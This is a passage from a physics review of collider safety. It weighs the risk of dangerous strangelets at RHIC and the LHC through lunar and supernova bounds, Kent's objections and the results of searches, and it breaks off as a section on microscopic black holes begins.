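A strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter is stable in bulk, and so far nobody has found any. Stable strangelets left over from cosmic collisions would probably be positively charged and look like unusually heavy atoms. For example, Jaffe and colleagues say that a strangelet with the mass of 100 nucleons and a charge of 7 would behave chemically like nitrogen. Physicists used an accelerator at Yale to search for such atoms in lunar soil from the Apollo missions and found none. *Strange quark matter as dark matter* (2024) gives the resulting limit as less than one part in $10^{16}$ for the masses and charges covered. *Search for stable Strange Quark Matter in lunar soil* (2009) reports that this limit conflicts with a possible strangelet of charge 8 recorded by the cosmic-ray detector AMS-01. The orbiting PAMELA detector found no strangelets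 in data from 2006 to 2009. Das (2025), in *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts*, lists no confirmed detection in cosmic rays or at colliders. These null results make stable strange matter less likely, though it could exist in forms too rare to have been detected.

Very small strangelets would also have to be long-lived to be dangerous. Two gold nuclei contain only 394 nucleons, and a collision could make only a much smaller lump. Creating a surface takes energy, and a small lump has more surface for its size. Ellis and colleagues estimated the extra energy at about 50 MeV per baryon for a strangelet of mass number 20 and 85 MeV for one of mass number 10. *Sub-stellar Strange Quark Matter Objects* (2026) uses parameters for which strange matter is stable in bulk, and still gets 1,070 MeV per baryon at mass number 100 and 1,191 MeV at mass number 12,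 both far above iron's 930 MeV. The figure for the smaller lump even exceeds the mass of the Lambda particle (about 1,116 MeV), and *Strangelets* notes that strange matter above that energy would dissolve into Lambdas immediately. A dangerous strangelet would have to survive for about $10^{-7}$ seconds to leave the detector and come to rest, but Jaffe and colleagues expected those that decay by shedding nucleons to last less than $10^{-8}$ seconds.

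Its most stable charge would also have to be negative. An up quark has a charge of $+2/3$, and down and strange quarks have $-1/3$ each, so the charges of equal numbers of the three cancel. Because strange quarks are heavier, there should be slightly fewer of them, which leaves a small positive charge. The strong force pushes light quarks apart more than heavy ones, and if the push were strong enough, strange quarks would outnumber the others and make the charge negative. But the same push makes the lump less likely to hold together, which is why Jaffe and colleagues considered negative strange matter extremely unlikely.

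Finally, a collision would have to be able to make such an object. Jaffe and colleagues thought this was one of the least plausible steps in the scenario.

### How a negative strangelet would grow

Once a slow, negatively charged strangelet had stopped in the metal or concrete around RHIC, it would fall into ever tighter orbits around a nucleus until the two touched. It would then absorb some of the nucleus's protons and neutrons, releasing energy and becoming positively charged. The positive charge would repel other nuclei until the strangelet's quarks had captured enough electrons to make it negative again, and the cycle would repeat.

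A single quark might take a long time to capture an electron, but a larger strangelet has more quarks that can do so. Its growth would therefore be exponential, at least until the energy it released began to vaporize the surrounding material and drive it away. Dar and colleagues estimate that at about 0.3 nanograms the strangelet would be too heavy for solid matter to support and would fall to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 nanograms, or roughly $10^{15}$ nucleons, it would be larger than an atom. Its charge would no longer matter much, because gravity and the thermal motion of the surrounding atoms could keep bringing it matter.

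A positive strangelet in ordinary matter would do none of this, because electrical repulsion would keep it away from other nuclei, just as it keeps ordinary nuclei from fusing at room temperature. To check, Jaffe and colleagues calculated how often a strangelet with a charge of 6 and about as many nucleons as two gold nuclei would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature. They got about $10^{-200{,}000}$ times per second. (The inside of the Sun, where nuclei do fuse, is a different matter.)

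Jaffe and colleagues also saw several ways a negative strangelet might stop growing. It might reach a size at which the stable form is positive, find no slightly larger stable form to grow into, or break apart from the energy released. They did not rely on any of these, because nobody could calculate them with confidence.

Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, then gave a reason to expect the first of them. Heavy quarks tend to avoid the surface of a lump, so a strangelet has fewer strange quarks near its edge and loses some of its negative charge. For a strangelet of mass number $A$ and charge $Z$, the effect adds about

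$$\frac{\Delta Z}{A} \approx 0.3\,A^{-1/3}$$

to the charge per baryon. At $A = 1{,}000$ that is 0.03. In Madsen's model, strange matter that is stable and negative in bulk has a charge per baryon of at most about $-10^{-6}$, or $-10^{-3}$ if the strong force is set unusually high. The surface effect easily outweighs either. Stable strangelets come out positive from about 100 baryons up to $10^{18}$ in the first case and $10^7$ in the second.

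Some strangelets smaller than that might still be negative. But to grow from 20 baryons to the $10^{15}$ at which charge stops mattering, a strangelet would have to pass through sizes at which it repels nuclei, and it would stop growing there. Madsen concluded that this rules out the disaster. The calculation is approximate and least reliable when the strong force is set high, which is also when negative strange matter is possible. But the result depends mainly on strange quarks being scarcer near the surface, which Madsen expects in any model of stable strangelets.

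### Making a cold object in a hot collision

Strangelets are fragile, so they would be hard to make in heavy-ion collisions. Like nuclei, they would have binding energies of at most tens of MeV per baryon, whereas the collisions reach temperatures equivalent to more than 100 MeV. Jaffe and colleagues repeat a comparison of making a strangelet this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. Forming one would also require bringing strange quarks together with the original nucleons, but new strange quarks appear mostly in the middle of the collision, while most of those nucleons carry on with the fragments of the two nuclei.

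A negative strangelet is harder to make than a positive one of the same size because it contains more strange quarks. A strangelet with baryon number $A$, charge $Z$, and equal numbers of up and down quarks contains $A - 2Z$ strange quarks. For $A = 20$, that is 12 strange quarks at charge $+4$ and 22 at charge $-1$.

The Brookhaven committee estimated the odds with a coalescence model, in which particles that leave the collision close together and at similar speeds stick to one another. Experiments at the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an earlier Brookhaven accelerator that fired gold nuclei at stationary targets, had found that each additional nucleon makes a cluster about 50 times rarer. For each strange quark the committee used another factor of 0.2. Nearly every collision makes a deuteron, which has two nucleons, so a strangelet with $A = 20$ and $Z = -1$ needs 18 more baryons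 and 22 strange quarks:

$$0.02^{18} \times 0.2^{22} \approx 10^{-46}.$$

That is one such strangelet in about $10^{46}$ collisions. Over the $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions planned for RHIC, the chance of making one is about $2 \times 10^{-35}$. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes any suitable cluster of particles would turn into strange matter. Based on the AGS data, the factor for strangeness might also be as low as 0.03, which would reduce the rate to one strangelet in $10^{64}$ collisions.

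Peter Braun-Munzinger and Johanna Stachel studied collisions at the AGS using a rival approach, which treats the particles as coming from a hot gas in equilibrium. For a positive strangelet with $A = 20$ and 16 strange quarks, they found a yield of about $2 \times 10^{-27}$ per nearly head-on collision. The coalescence factors give about $10^{-42}$ for the same object, so the two methods disagree by some 15 orders of magnitude. Even at the higher yield, the chance of producing one over RHIC's lifetime is only about $10^{-16}$, and a negative strangelet would be much rarer.

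Both models predict that strangelets become rarer as the energy rises, because the collision is hotter and the original nucleons are more spread out. Jaffe and colleagues therefore thought that a disaster was less likely at RHIC than at older, weaker machines. The only proposed exception was "strangeness distillation", in which the hot quark matter made in a collision would cool by evaporating from its surface. The escaping particles would carry away strange antiquarks and leave a surplus of strange quarks. RHIC's data later counted against this. Ellis and colleagues report that the hot matter expands at about half the speed of light and falls apart within $10^{-23}$ seconds, too fast for slow evaporation, and that strange quarks and antiquarks show no sign of separating.

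The data fit the hot-gas model very well, and Ellis and colleagues used the model to predict that each additional nucleon would make a nucleus about 300 times rarer at the LHC. The chance that the hot gas would produce even one ordinary nucleus of mass number 10 during the whole programme was about $10^{-13}$, and a strangelet of that size should be rarer still. The LHC Safety Assessment Group has since reported that measurements at the LHC sharpened this argument.

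Direct searches are much less informative. Experiments at the AGS found no strangelets and set a limit of about one strangelet per $10^9$ collisions. RHIC's STAR experiment set a limit of one per million nearly head-on gold collisions. A machine that makes $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions could produce many strangelets without exceeding either limit.

### Counting impacts on the Moon

Jaffe and colleagues used cosmic rays to find a limit that did not depend on these production models. When a cosmic ray reaches the Earth, a star or a gas giant, it usually hits a light nucleus in the atmosphere or outer layers, and such a collision is a poor approximation of one between gold nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays directly hit its rock, which contains iron, a heavier element.

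At six Apollo landing sites, iron oxide ranged from 4.2% to 17.2% of the soil by weight. The committee used 4%, slightly below the lowest value, which means that about 1.2% of the atoms are iron.

About $5 \times 10^{12}$ iron nuclei with at least 10 GeV per nucleon, roughly the energy of the AGS, hit the Moon every second. If 1.2% of them strike iron, there are $6 \times 10^{10}$ iron-on-iron collisions per second. The Moon is about 5 billion years old, or $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, so the total is about $10^{28}$ collisions.

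Matching RHIC's collision energy takes a cosmic ray with 20 TeV per nucleon, 2,000 times as much. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls as the energy to the power −1.7, so the count drops by a factor of $2{,}000^{1.7}$, or about 400,000, to around $2 \times 10^{22}$ collisions. Requiring a projectile as heavy as gold reduces the count by another factor of $10^5$, because such nuclei are rare.

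Most strangelets made in these collisions would have broken up before they stopped. The committee assumed that only one in a million survived slowing down, relative to those made at RHIC. It then divided RHIC's $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions by the reduced number of lunar collisions.

| Collision on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | After the factor of $10^{-6}$ | Bound on a disaster at RHIC |
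|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | $10^{28}$ | $10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | $10^{23}$ | $10^{17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | 1 |

The bounds cover all ten years of RHIC's planned operation. The committee preferred the first bound because it expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and considered iron a reasonable choice of heavy nucleus. The last bound is too weak to rule anything out. Dar and colleagues had used similar reasoning with lead nuclei to reach a bound of about one in a thousand for five years of running, before accounting for the strangelets' speed.

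The evidence from the Moon's survival may also be subject to an observation selection effect. Dar and colleagues expected strange matter to release several MeV for every nucleon it absorbed. Converting the whole Moon would therefore release roughly as much energy as the Sun gives off in 3,000 years. If that had happened quickly, nobody on Earth would have survived to observe it. Small asteroids are better evidence in this respect, because people could have survived the loss of a few. Like the Moon, they lack atmospheres. Dar and colleagues thought asteroids led to a stronger limit than the Moon, because an asteroid turned into strange matter could fall into the Sun and destroy it.

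### Iron in place of gold

The strongest bounds depend on the assumption that a collision between two iron nuclei is about as likely to make a dangerous strangelet as one between two gold nuclei. Two iron nuclei together have 112 nucleons, more than enough for a strangelet of mass number 20. But if strangelets formed only in larger collisions, the number of iron collisions would be irrelevant. Gold-on-gold collisions would be the fairest comparison, and the Moon has far too little gold to give a useful limit. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that if only gold-on-gold collisions count, the lunar bound fails whatever the strangelets' speed.

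The choice of energy matters nearly as much. For iron, the limit is 500,000 times weaker at RHIC's energy than at the AGS's. Accepting the stronger limit means relying on the prediction that strangelets become rarer at higher energies, so even this bound from nature is partly theoretical.

### Strangelets that start out slow

The factor of one in a million depends on how many strangelets would emerge slowly enough to stop. The committee assumed that any collision with a nucleus in the soil would destroy a strangelet, and calculated how far one would travel before it stopped. For $A = 20$ and $Z = -1$, the chance of surviving is

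$$P \approx e^{-350(\gamma - 1)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the strangelet's Lorentz factor in the Moon's frame. At a tenth of the speed of light this is about 17%. At a fifth it is less than one in a thousand, and at three tenths about one in 20 million. In practice, only strangelets that were slow from the start could have threatened the Moon.

To estimate how many there would be, the committee used rapidity, a measure of a particle's speed along the beam that remains convenient near the speed of light. A nucleus in the lunar soil has a rapidity of zero. A cosmic ray equivalent to RHIC's beams has a rapidity of nearly 11, and the centre of mass is halfway between. In the committee's best guess, the number of strangelets at a low rapidity $y$ is proportional to

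$$y^a e^{-by}.$$

This means that they form mostly near the two nuclei, where the nucleons are, and that their number falls to zero at $y = 0$ as a power of $y$. The larger $a$ is, the fewer slow ones there are. For $a = 1$, about 3 in 1,000 of the strangelets would survive on the Moon, and for $a = 4$ about 5 in 100 million. At RHIC, where the centre of mass is at rest, the fraction is around 1 or 2% throughout. Dividing one by the other for $a = 4$ gives about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and the committee rounded this down to $10^{-6}$. (For $a = 1$ and $a = 2$ the review's ratios do not follow from its own survival figures, but this doesn't affect the bounds, because both cases are much milder than the one it adopted.)

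Nobody has measured $a$ for strangelets. Raising $a$ from 3 to 4 weakens the bound by a factor of about 70, and each further step would weaken it by a factor of several tens. The bound of $10^{-5}$ for iron at RHIC's energy could still be useful after one or two more steps, but not many.

Dar and colleagues' worst case was that strangelets form only at central rapidity, meaning at rest relative to the collision's centre of mass. Strangelets made on the Moon at RHIC's collision energy would then have a Lorentz factor of about 100, and the formula gives each a survival chance of about $e^{-35{,}000}$, or one in $10^{15{,}000}$. Far too few cosmic rays have hit the Moon to make up for that, so in this case its survival sets no bound.

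This assumption would also weaken the evidence from the safe record of earlier experiments. Dar and colleagues note that RHIC would need 100 years to match the number of lead collisions that NA50, an experiment at CERN, had already recorded. But NA50 used a stationary target, so any strangelets formed at central rapidity would have been moving fast and would probably have broken up.

Jaffe and colleagues called the assumption bizarre. High-energy collisions are expected to produce particles at roughly the same rate over a wide range of rapidities around the centre, so there is no reason for strangelets to appear only at the exact middle of that range. They also pointed out that removing the lunar bound would not make a disaster any more likely, and they did not treat the bound as central to their case. Dar and colleagues used collisions in space and the rate of supernovae to get a limit that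 held even under this worst-case assumption.

### What the copper collisions added

When the committee wrote its review, nobody had compared heavy nuclei of different sizes at RHIC's energy. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which have about 63 nucleons, close to iron's 56. In 2008, Ellis and colleagues used the results to check both assumptions behind the lunar bound.

On the first assumption, that iron can stand in for gold, they report that the hot-gas model that fits the particles from gold collisions also fits those from copper. If the smaller collisions behaved fundamentally differently, the model should have failed for one of them. On the second assumption, they found that every kind of particle measured at RHIC had velocities spread at least about as widely as the committee had assumed for strangelets. None appeared only at central rapidity, as strangelets would have to in Dar and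 colleagues' worst case.

These measurements make both assumptions more credible, but they are indirect. The particles measured contain at most three strange quarks, while a dangerous strangelet of mass number 20 would contain about 22. If strangelets form in the same way as other particles, the lunar bound for iron is sound. The bound might not cover an unknown process that worked only in the largest collisions, or only for objects at rest in the middle of the collision. Copper collisions would be unlikely to reveal such a process because they would not trigger it.

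## Strangelets made between the stars and the rate of supernovae

If strangelets form only at rest relative to a collision's centre of mass, any made on the Moon would start out at nearly the speed of light and break up, so the Moon's survival is no evidence against them. Dar and colleagues wanted a limit that covered these strangelets too, so they considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Two cosmic rays occasionally meet almost head-on with nearly equal energies, and their momenta cancel much as they do at RHIC. A strangelet from such a collision could be slow enough to survive, mix with the surrounding gas and end up in a newly formed star. If it then consumed the star, astronomers should see the explosion.

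### Counting head-on collisions

A strangelet counts as slow here if it moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, each of its baryons has about 5 MeV of kinetic energy, slightly less than the roughly 7 MeV that binds a nucleon into a typical nucleus. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets are bound about as tightly as nuclei, so one this slow would have a fair chance of surviving a collision. To produce a strangelet this slow, two cosmic rays must have energies within about 10% of each other, and only about 4% of their collisions are close enough to head-on.

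The calculation counts only collisions between lead nuclei, which are close to gold in size, in which each nucleus has at least RHIC's beam energy of 20 TeV. Nobody had measured the amount of lead in cosmic rays at that energy, so Dar and colleagues estimated it from the amount of iron, using the lower-energy ratio of three lead-like nuclei to 100,000 iron nuclei. By this estimate, there is about one such lead nucleus in every cube of space 200 kilometres on a side.

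Let $p$ be the probability that a single gold collision at RHIC makes a slow strangelet, and let $v$ be the highest speed at which one survives, as a fraction of the speed of light $c$. The number of slow strangelets that form per cubic centimetre per second is then

$$R = 2c\,p\,\sigma f\int_{E_{\rm beam}}^{\infty}dE_1\int_{(1-v)E_1}^{(1+v)E_1}dE_2\,\frac{dn}{dE_1}\frac{dn}{dE_2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the target area that one lead nucleus presents to another ($6.5 \times 10^{-24}$ square centimetres), $f = 4v^2$ is the fraction of collisions that are close enough to head-on, and $dn/dE$ is the density of lead nuclei at each energy. Over 10 billion years, the density of strangelets builds up to

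$$n \approx 10^{-41}\,p\left(\frac{v}{0.1}\right)^3\left(\frac{20\ {\rm TeV}}{E_{\rm beam}}\right)^{3.2}\ {\rm per\ cubic\ centimetre}.$$

These strangelets would stay close to where they formed. The galaxy's magnetic field would confine a strangelet with 20 baryons and one unit of charge to a region about 20 million kilometres in size, and collisions with hydrogen would bring it to rest within about five million years.

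Interstellar gas has roughly one atom per cubic centimetre, and a star like the Sun needs about $10^{57}$ atoms. The gas for one star therefore once filled about $10^{57}$ cubic centimetres, a cube about ten light years on a side. Multiplying that volume by $10^{-41}p$ gives $10^{16}p$ strangelets per star. About $10^{16}$ suitable collisions had thus already occurred in the gas that formed each star, as many as 50,000 RHICs would make in their planned lifetimes.

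### From strangelets to supernovae

Turning a Sun-like star into strange matter would release about $10^{46}$ joules, a hundred times the energy that an ordinary supernova puts into light and motion. Dar and colleagues took a typical galaxy to have 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. If $10^{16}p$ is the chance that a star contains a strangelet, strangelets would destroy stars in such a galaxy at a rate of

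$$\frac{2.5\times10^{10}\times10^{16}\,p}{10^{10}\ {\rm years}} = 2.5\times10^{16}\,p\ {\rm per\ year}.$$

Astronomers would almost certainly have noticed a new kind of supernova that raised the total by half. If there are fewer than 2.5 of these per thousand years, then $p < 10^{-19}$. For the $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions planned at RHIC, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet is then below $2 \times 10^{-8}$. At the maximum rate this limit allows, RHIC would have to run for 500 million years to make one.

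The observation selection effect doesn't weaken this evidence, because people on Earth would survive a supernova in a distant galaxy and could count it. The cosmic-ray numbers are less certain. The calculation uses the square of lead's abundance, so if lead were ten times rarer at high energies than Dar and colleagues assumed, the limit would be a hundred times weaker. They also assumed cosmic rays near Earth are typical of galaxies like ours.

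Jaffe and colleagues reproduced the result with slightly different inputs and thought it far too cautious. If iron is nearly as good as gold at making strangelets, and the lower energies of the AGS are at least as favorable as RHIC's, many more natural collisions count. They put the resulting bound near $10^{-21}$. (The factors they list would actually give about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.)

The cautious version is much less reassuring for the LHC. If strangelets form only above the LHC's energy, the limit on $p$ weakens by a factor of about 53,000, because cosmic rays become rarer so quickly as energy rises. The bound for the roughly 300 billion heavy-ion collisions that CERN has counted is then only about one in 600. Dar and colleagues recognised the problem and noted that accepting iron as a substitute for lead would improve the limit by about 11 orders of magnitude. A strong version of this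 bound for the LHC therefore needs the same assumption about iron as the lunar bound.

### If stars died slowly

A strangelet might take so long to consume a star that nobody would recognise it as a supernova. Dar and colleagues replied that only conversions that take less than about 10 billion years matter, because the Sun will have swollen and engulfed the Earth by then. They also argued that a strangelet would grow faster in a star than in the Earth, because a star's interior is hotter and under greater pressure. If the speed of the surrounding particles determines how fast it grows, a strangelet at the centre of a Sun-like star would consume the star in about 130 years.

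A star that released $10^{46}$ joules in less than about 300 years would outshine its entire galaxy, so astronomers would notice it as they do a supernova. If the process took longer, each dying star would be dimmer, but more would be dying at any one time. Dar and colleagues required only that the combined light of the dying stars not exceed that of the galaxy's normal stars. This requirement again gives $p < 10^{-19}$, even for a conversion lasting 10 billion years.

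They then considered a more pessimistic case, in which a star takes a hundred times as long to convert as the Earth does. This weakens the limit to $10^{-17}$, or $2 \times 10^{-6}$ over RHIC's planned life.

Dar and colleagues acknowledged that someone could invent a hypothesis to escape the argument. For example, strange matter might be stable only up to about the mass of the Earth. The Earth would then be destroyed, but a star would only acquire a small strange core that would be hard to detect. They calculated that this would require tuning the underlying theory to one part in $10^{49}$, which they took as the probability that the hypothesis is true. (The ratio they describe, of a nucleus's binding energy to the Earth's rest energy, is closer to $10^{-54}$.) Their probability is a guess about which theories are likely, but it is hard to see why the laws of nuclear physics would put the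 limit near the mass of a planet.

### Kent's objections

Dar and colleagues called their limit "fool-proof". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, appointed himself devil's advocate and examined it. He argued that no bound comes from observation alone, and that anyone who quotes a probability of $10^{-8}$ needs to be about that confident in every assumption behind it. He did not argue that RHIC was dangerous, but he found four ways in which a strangelet might be deadly on Earth without ever destroying a star.

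His most serious objection concerns how long a strangelet lasts. One made at RHIC would come to rest in solid matter within about $10^{-7}$ seconds, and absorbing nuclei could make it larger and more stable. One made in interstellar space would have almost nothing to absorb and would have to last for millions of years before a star formed around it. Kent pointed out that a strangelet that lasted between about $10^{-6}$ seconds and a million years could destroy the Earth while leaving almost no trace among the stars. Jaffe and colleagues accepted the point and thanked Kent and Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the alarm, for raising it.

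They still called the scenario "highly contrived". It requires the strangelet to fall apart by shedding baryons, because one that gave off only an electron or a gamma ray would keep all its baryons and could still end up in a star. Shedding baryons usually takes about $10^{-23}$ seconds. When the strangelet first has to change some of its quarks, Jaffe and colleagues estimate that it takes at most about $10^{-7}$ seconds. These estimates come from crude models, so they do not rule out a somewhat longer life. But longer-lived strangelets would have to be larger, and a collision is much less likely to make a large one.

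Kent thought the weakest step in the supernova argument was the assumption that strangelets survive at up to a tenth of the speed of light. The bound depends on the cube of that speed. If strangelets broke up above a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound for RHIC would rise from $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and at a thousandth it would be 2%. However, a baryon moving at a hundredth of the speed of light has only about 0.05 MeV of kinetic energy. A strangelet that broke up that easily would probably not survive absorbing its first nucleus, which should release several MeV per nucleon. Hydrogen is also less likely to break up a strangelet than the metal around a collider. At a tenth of the speed of light, a proton hits a strangelet with less than 5 MeV in total, while an iron nucleus hits it with about 260 MeV.

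The gas between the stars is mostly hydrogen, whereas a collider's surroundings contain many heavier nuclei. Kent therefore suggested that strangelets might become harmless when they absorb hydrogen but keep growing when they absorb larger nuclei. This would require an odd pattern of stability. To escape detection, the strangelets would also have to become something that is safe even inside a star. Becoming positively charged would not be enough because, as Kent noted, the pressure inside a star could overcome the electrical repulsion that keeps a positive strangelet from growing on Earth.

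(Kent drew a practical conclusion from this. If RHIC made positive strangelets, nobody should put old detector parts on a spacecraft bound for the Sun. The supernova limit applies to positive strangelets too, while the lunar limit does not. Ellis and colleagues saw the need to transport a strangelet to the Sun as one more unlikely assumption.)

His remaining suggestion was that a strangelet might speed up again. Each time it absorbed a hydrogen nucleus and threw off decay products, it would recoil in a random direction, and after enough recoils it might be moving fast enough to break up. This is implausible at the assumed break-up speed. Ejecting a 5 MeV electron would change the velocity of a 20-baryon strangelet by about 0.03% of the speed of light, and ejecting a 10 MeV proton would change it by less than 1% of the speed of light. The recoils would partly cancel and would have less effect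 as the strangelet grew, so this suggestion, too, would require a much lower break-up speed.

### Defeating both bounds at once

The lunar bound assumes that a strangelet starts out slow, though it then has plenty of solid matter to absorb. The interstellar bound instead assumes that strangelets last until a star forms, but suitable collisions in interstellar space leave even centrally produced ones slow.

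| Assumption about strangelets | Lunar bound | Interstellar bound |
|---|---|---|
| They form only at rest in the centre of mass | Fails | Holds |
| Only two nuclei as heavy as gold can make them | Fails | Holds |
| They last more than $10^{-7}$ seconds but decay before a star forms | Holds | Fails |
| Hydrogen makes them harmless, even inside a star | Holds | Fails |
| They break up at a hundredth of the speed of light | About 10,000 times weaker | 1,000 times weaker |

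The single assumption in the last row weakens both bounds, but neither becomes useless. With the steepest rapidity distribution that Jaffe and colleagues considered, their preferred lunar bound rises from $2 \times 10^{-11}$ to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Both bounds would become useless only if the strangelet were too fragile to be dangerous.

Otherwise, both bounds fail only if at least two assumptions are true, one about how collisions make strangelets and another about what happens to them afterwards. If the two are independent and each is unlikely, it is much less likely that both are true than that either one is.

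They might not be independent, though, because both bounds fail in a single, fairly natural scenario. Suppose that strangelets last longer the larger they are, and that only a collision between two very heavy nuclei can make one large enough to last $10^{-7}$ seconds. Collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon would then make only small strangelets, which would decay before they stopped. Collisions between lead nuclei in space would make larger ones, but these too would decay long before a star formed.

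Its weakness is the rate of production. The coalescence factors that Jaffe and colleagues used give one negative strangelet of 20 baryons in about $10^{46}$ collisions, and one of 40 baryons with the same charge in about $10^{94}$. This reply relies on a theory of how strangelets form, and Dar and colleagues had set out to avoid relying on one.

Jaffe and colleagues conceded this in the 2000 revision of their review, which says that a worst-case analysis leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on dangerous strangelets at RHIC. Kent reports that they had changed their position considerably since the first version, in 1999. They attributed the lack of a limit to the worst-case method, because anyone who is free to bend the laws of physics can escape any limit. They relied instead on theoretical reasons to think that strangelets are unstable and very hard to make. In 2008 Ellis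 and colleagues still described the supernova argument as useful additional evidence, but stated that it fails if strangelets decay much faster than stars form.

### Particle yields at RHIC and the LHC

The evidence about production has improved a great deal since 2000. It comes mainly from the hot-gas model, also called the thermal model. In this model, the number of nuclei with $A$ nucleons, compared with the number that have one fewer, is about

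$$\frac{Y_A}{Y_{A-1}} \approx \exp\left(-\frac{m_N-\mu_B}{T}\right),$$

where $m_N$ is the mass of a nucleon (about 940 MeV) and $T$ is the temperature in energy units. The quantity $\mu_B$, called the baryon chemical potential, is larger when the gas contains a greater surplus of matter over antimatter.

As the collision energy rises, the temperature levels off at about 165 MeV. The same surplus of nucleons spreads over a larger volume, so $\mu_B$ falls. At the LHC it should be close to zero, which gives the factor of about 300 per nucleon that Ellis and colleagues predicted. At the AGS, where Jaffe and colleagues quote a temperature of 140 MeV and a $\mu_B$ of 540 MeV, the factor is only about 17. (The measured value there was closer to 50.)

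Ellis and colleagues calculated that, at the LHC, an ordinary nucleus of mass number 20 should be $10^{-49}$ times as common as a single nucleon. Coalescence models put the ratio between $10^{-53}$ and $10^{-46}$. By the first estimate, the chance of making even one such nucleus in tens of billions of nearly head-on collisions, each producing a few hundred nucleons, is about $10^{-36}$, and a strangelet of that size would be even less likely.

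These measurements are relevant to the assumptions under which the two empirical bounds fail. The model fits particles at central rapidity, where Dar and colleagues' worst case puts the strangelets. A strangelet's lifetime also doesn't matter if the collision cannot make one.

The LHC has since provided a test at higher energy. Ellis and colleagues expected a thousand heavy-ion collisions to be enough for a first check. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* reports that the first heavy-ion data confirmed the key ingredients of their estimate, and refers to a 2011 addendum on particles with several strange quarks. *Strangeness production in light-ion collisions with ALICE at the LHC* (2026) compares particles from oxygen collisions with those from proton and lead collisions. These particles still have at most three strange quarks, so drawing conclusions about strangelets from them still requires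 a long extrapolation.

### Direct searches

Collider searches are valuable mainly because they can detect strangelets that would decay too quickly to reach a star. Van Buren's *Negatively Charged Strangelet Search using the E864 Spectrometer at the AGS* looked for the dangerous, negative kind and found no candidates with a charge of −1 or −2 in about 14 billion nearly head-on collisions of gold with platinum. The search covered strangelets that last more than about 50 nanoseconds, which includes all of Kent's range. *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*, by Armstrong, Barish and colleagues, reports the experiment's final result of no strangelets of up to 100 baryons in about 30 billion such collisions.

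RHIC's own search could detect much shorter-lived strangelets, with lifetimes down to a tenth of a nanosecond. Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Strangelet Search at the BNL Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider*, used detectors 18 metres from the collision point, beyond magnets that deflect ordinary charged fragments. A strangelet has so little charge for its mass that it would fly almost straight on and deposit its energy in one narrow spot, whereas a group of neutrons would deposit energy over a wider area. The team found no strangelets in 61 million of the most central gold collisions.

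This search set only weak limits, and it also falls short as evidence of safety because it looked for strangelets moving forward at close to the beam's speed, while only slow ones could be dangerous.

Searches in nature test whether strange matter is stable. If it is, some or all neutron stars may be "strange stars", and collisions between them should scatter strangelets through the galaxy. The Moon is a good place to look because it has no magnetic field to turn them away and very little geological activity to bury them. *Strangelets* estimates that this makes a search of lunar soil about 10,000 times more sensitive than a search of material from the Earth. The Yale group found no strangelets in soil from a 15-gram Apollo 11 sample that had been exposed to cosmic rays for about 500 million years, according to *Search for stable Strange Quark Matter in lunar soil*. The search covered only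 masses between 42 and 70 atomic mass units. Theorists consider 80 to 140 more likely, but the group chose the lower range to check the candidate event from the AMS-01 detector.

Searches elsewhere have also found nothing definitive. *Finding strangelets in cosmic rays from HESS J1731-347* (2025) describes one at CERN that used lead collisions.

How strongly this counts against stable strange matter depends on the size of the lumps. *General relativistic hydrodynamic simulations of binary strange star mergers* (2024) estimates how much material two colliding strange stars would throw out. If that material broke into strangelets of 90 to 250 baryons, at least 600,000 should arrive per square metre per steradian each year, more than the PAMELA satellite experiment's limits allow. Lumps of 400 to 1,000 baryons would conflict with the limits from SLIM, another cosmic-ray detector. Lumps above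 about $10^{20}$ baryons would be so rare that current experiments would almost certainly miss them.

So strange matter could still be stable, and Das discusses the star HESS J1731-347 as a candidate strange star. If astronomers confirmed that identification, one of the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet would be much more credible. A collider would still have to make a strangelet that is small, long-lived and negatively charged. Neither a strange star nor the large lumps thrown out when two strange stars collide would show that a collider could do this.

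## Microscopic black holes and the survival of the Earth and the Sun

Black holes started the public alarm in 1999, but for RHIC they were the easiest danger to dismiss. Gravity between particles is so weak that Jaffe and colleagues needed only two short estimates. The first is based on the fact that a mass $M$ becomes a black hole only if it fits inside a radius of $2GM/c^2$, where $G$ is Newton's constant. For a mass packed into a region of radius $R$, the ratio

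$$k = \frac{2GM}{Rc^2}$$

therefore has to reach 1. The committee deliberately chose a large mass and a tiny radius for RHIC ($10^4$ GeV and $10^{-15}$ centimetres) and reported a ratio of $10^{-22}$. Those inputs actually give about $3 \times 10^{-33}$, so the published figure makes gravity look some 30 billion times stronger than it should.

The second estimate, for quantum effects, compares $GE^2$ with $\hbar c^5$, where $E$ is the collision energy and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant. For two particles colliding at 200 GeV, the ratio is about $10^{-34}$. At the LHC's 14 TeV, it is only about $10^{-30}$.

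### How extra dimensions change the estimate

Both estimates assume that gravity follows its familiar law down to the scale of a collision, around $10^{-20}$ metres at the LHC. Experiments had tested that law only down to a fraction of a millimetre, which is about 16 orders of magnitude larger.

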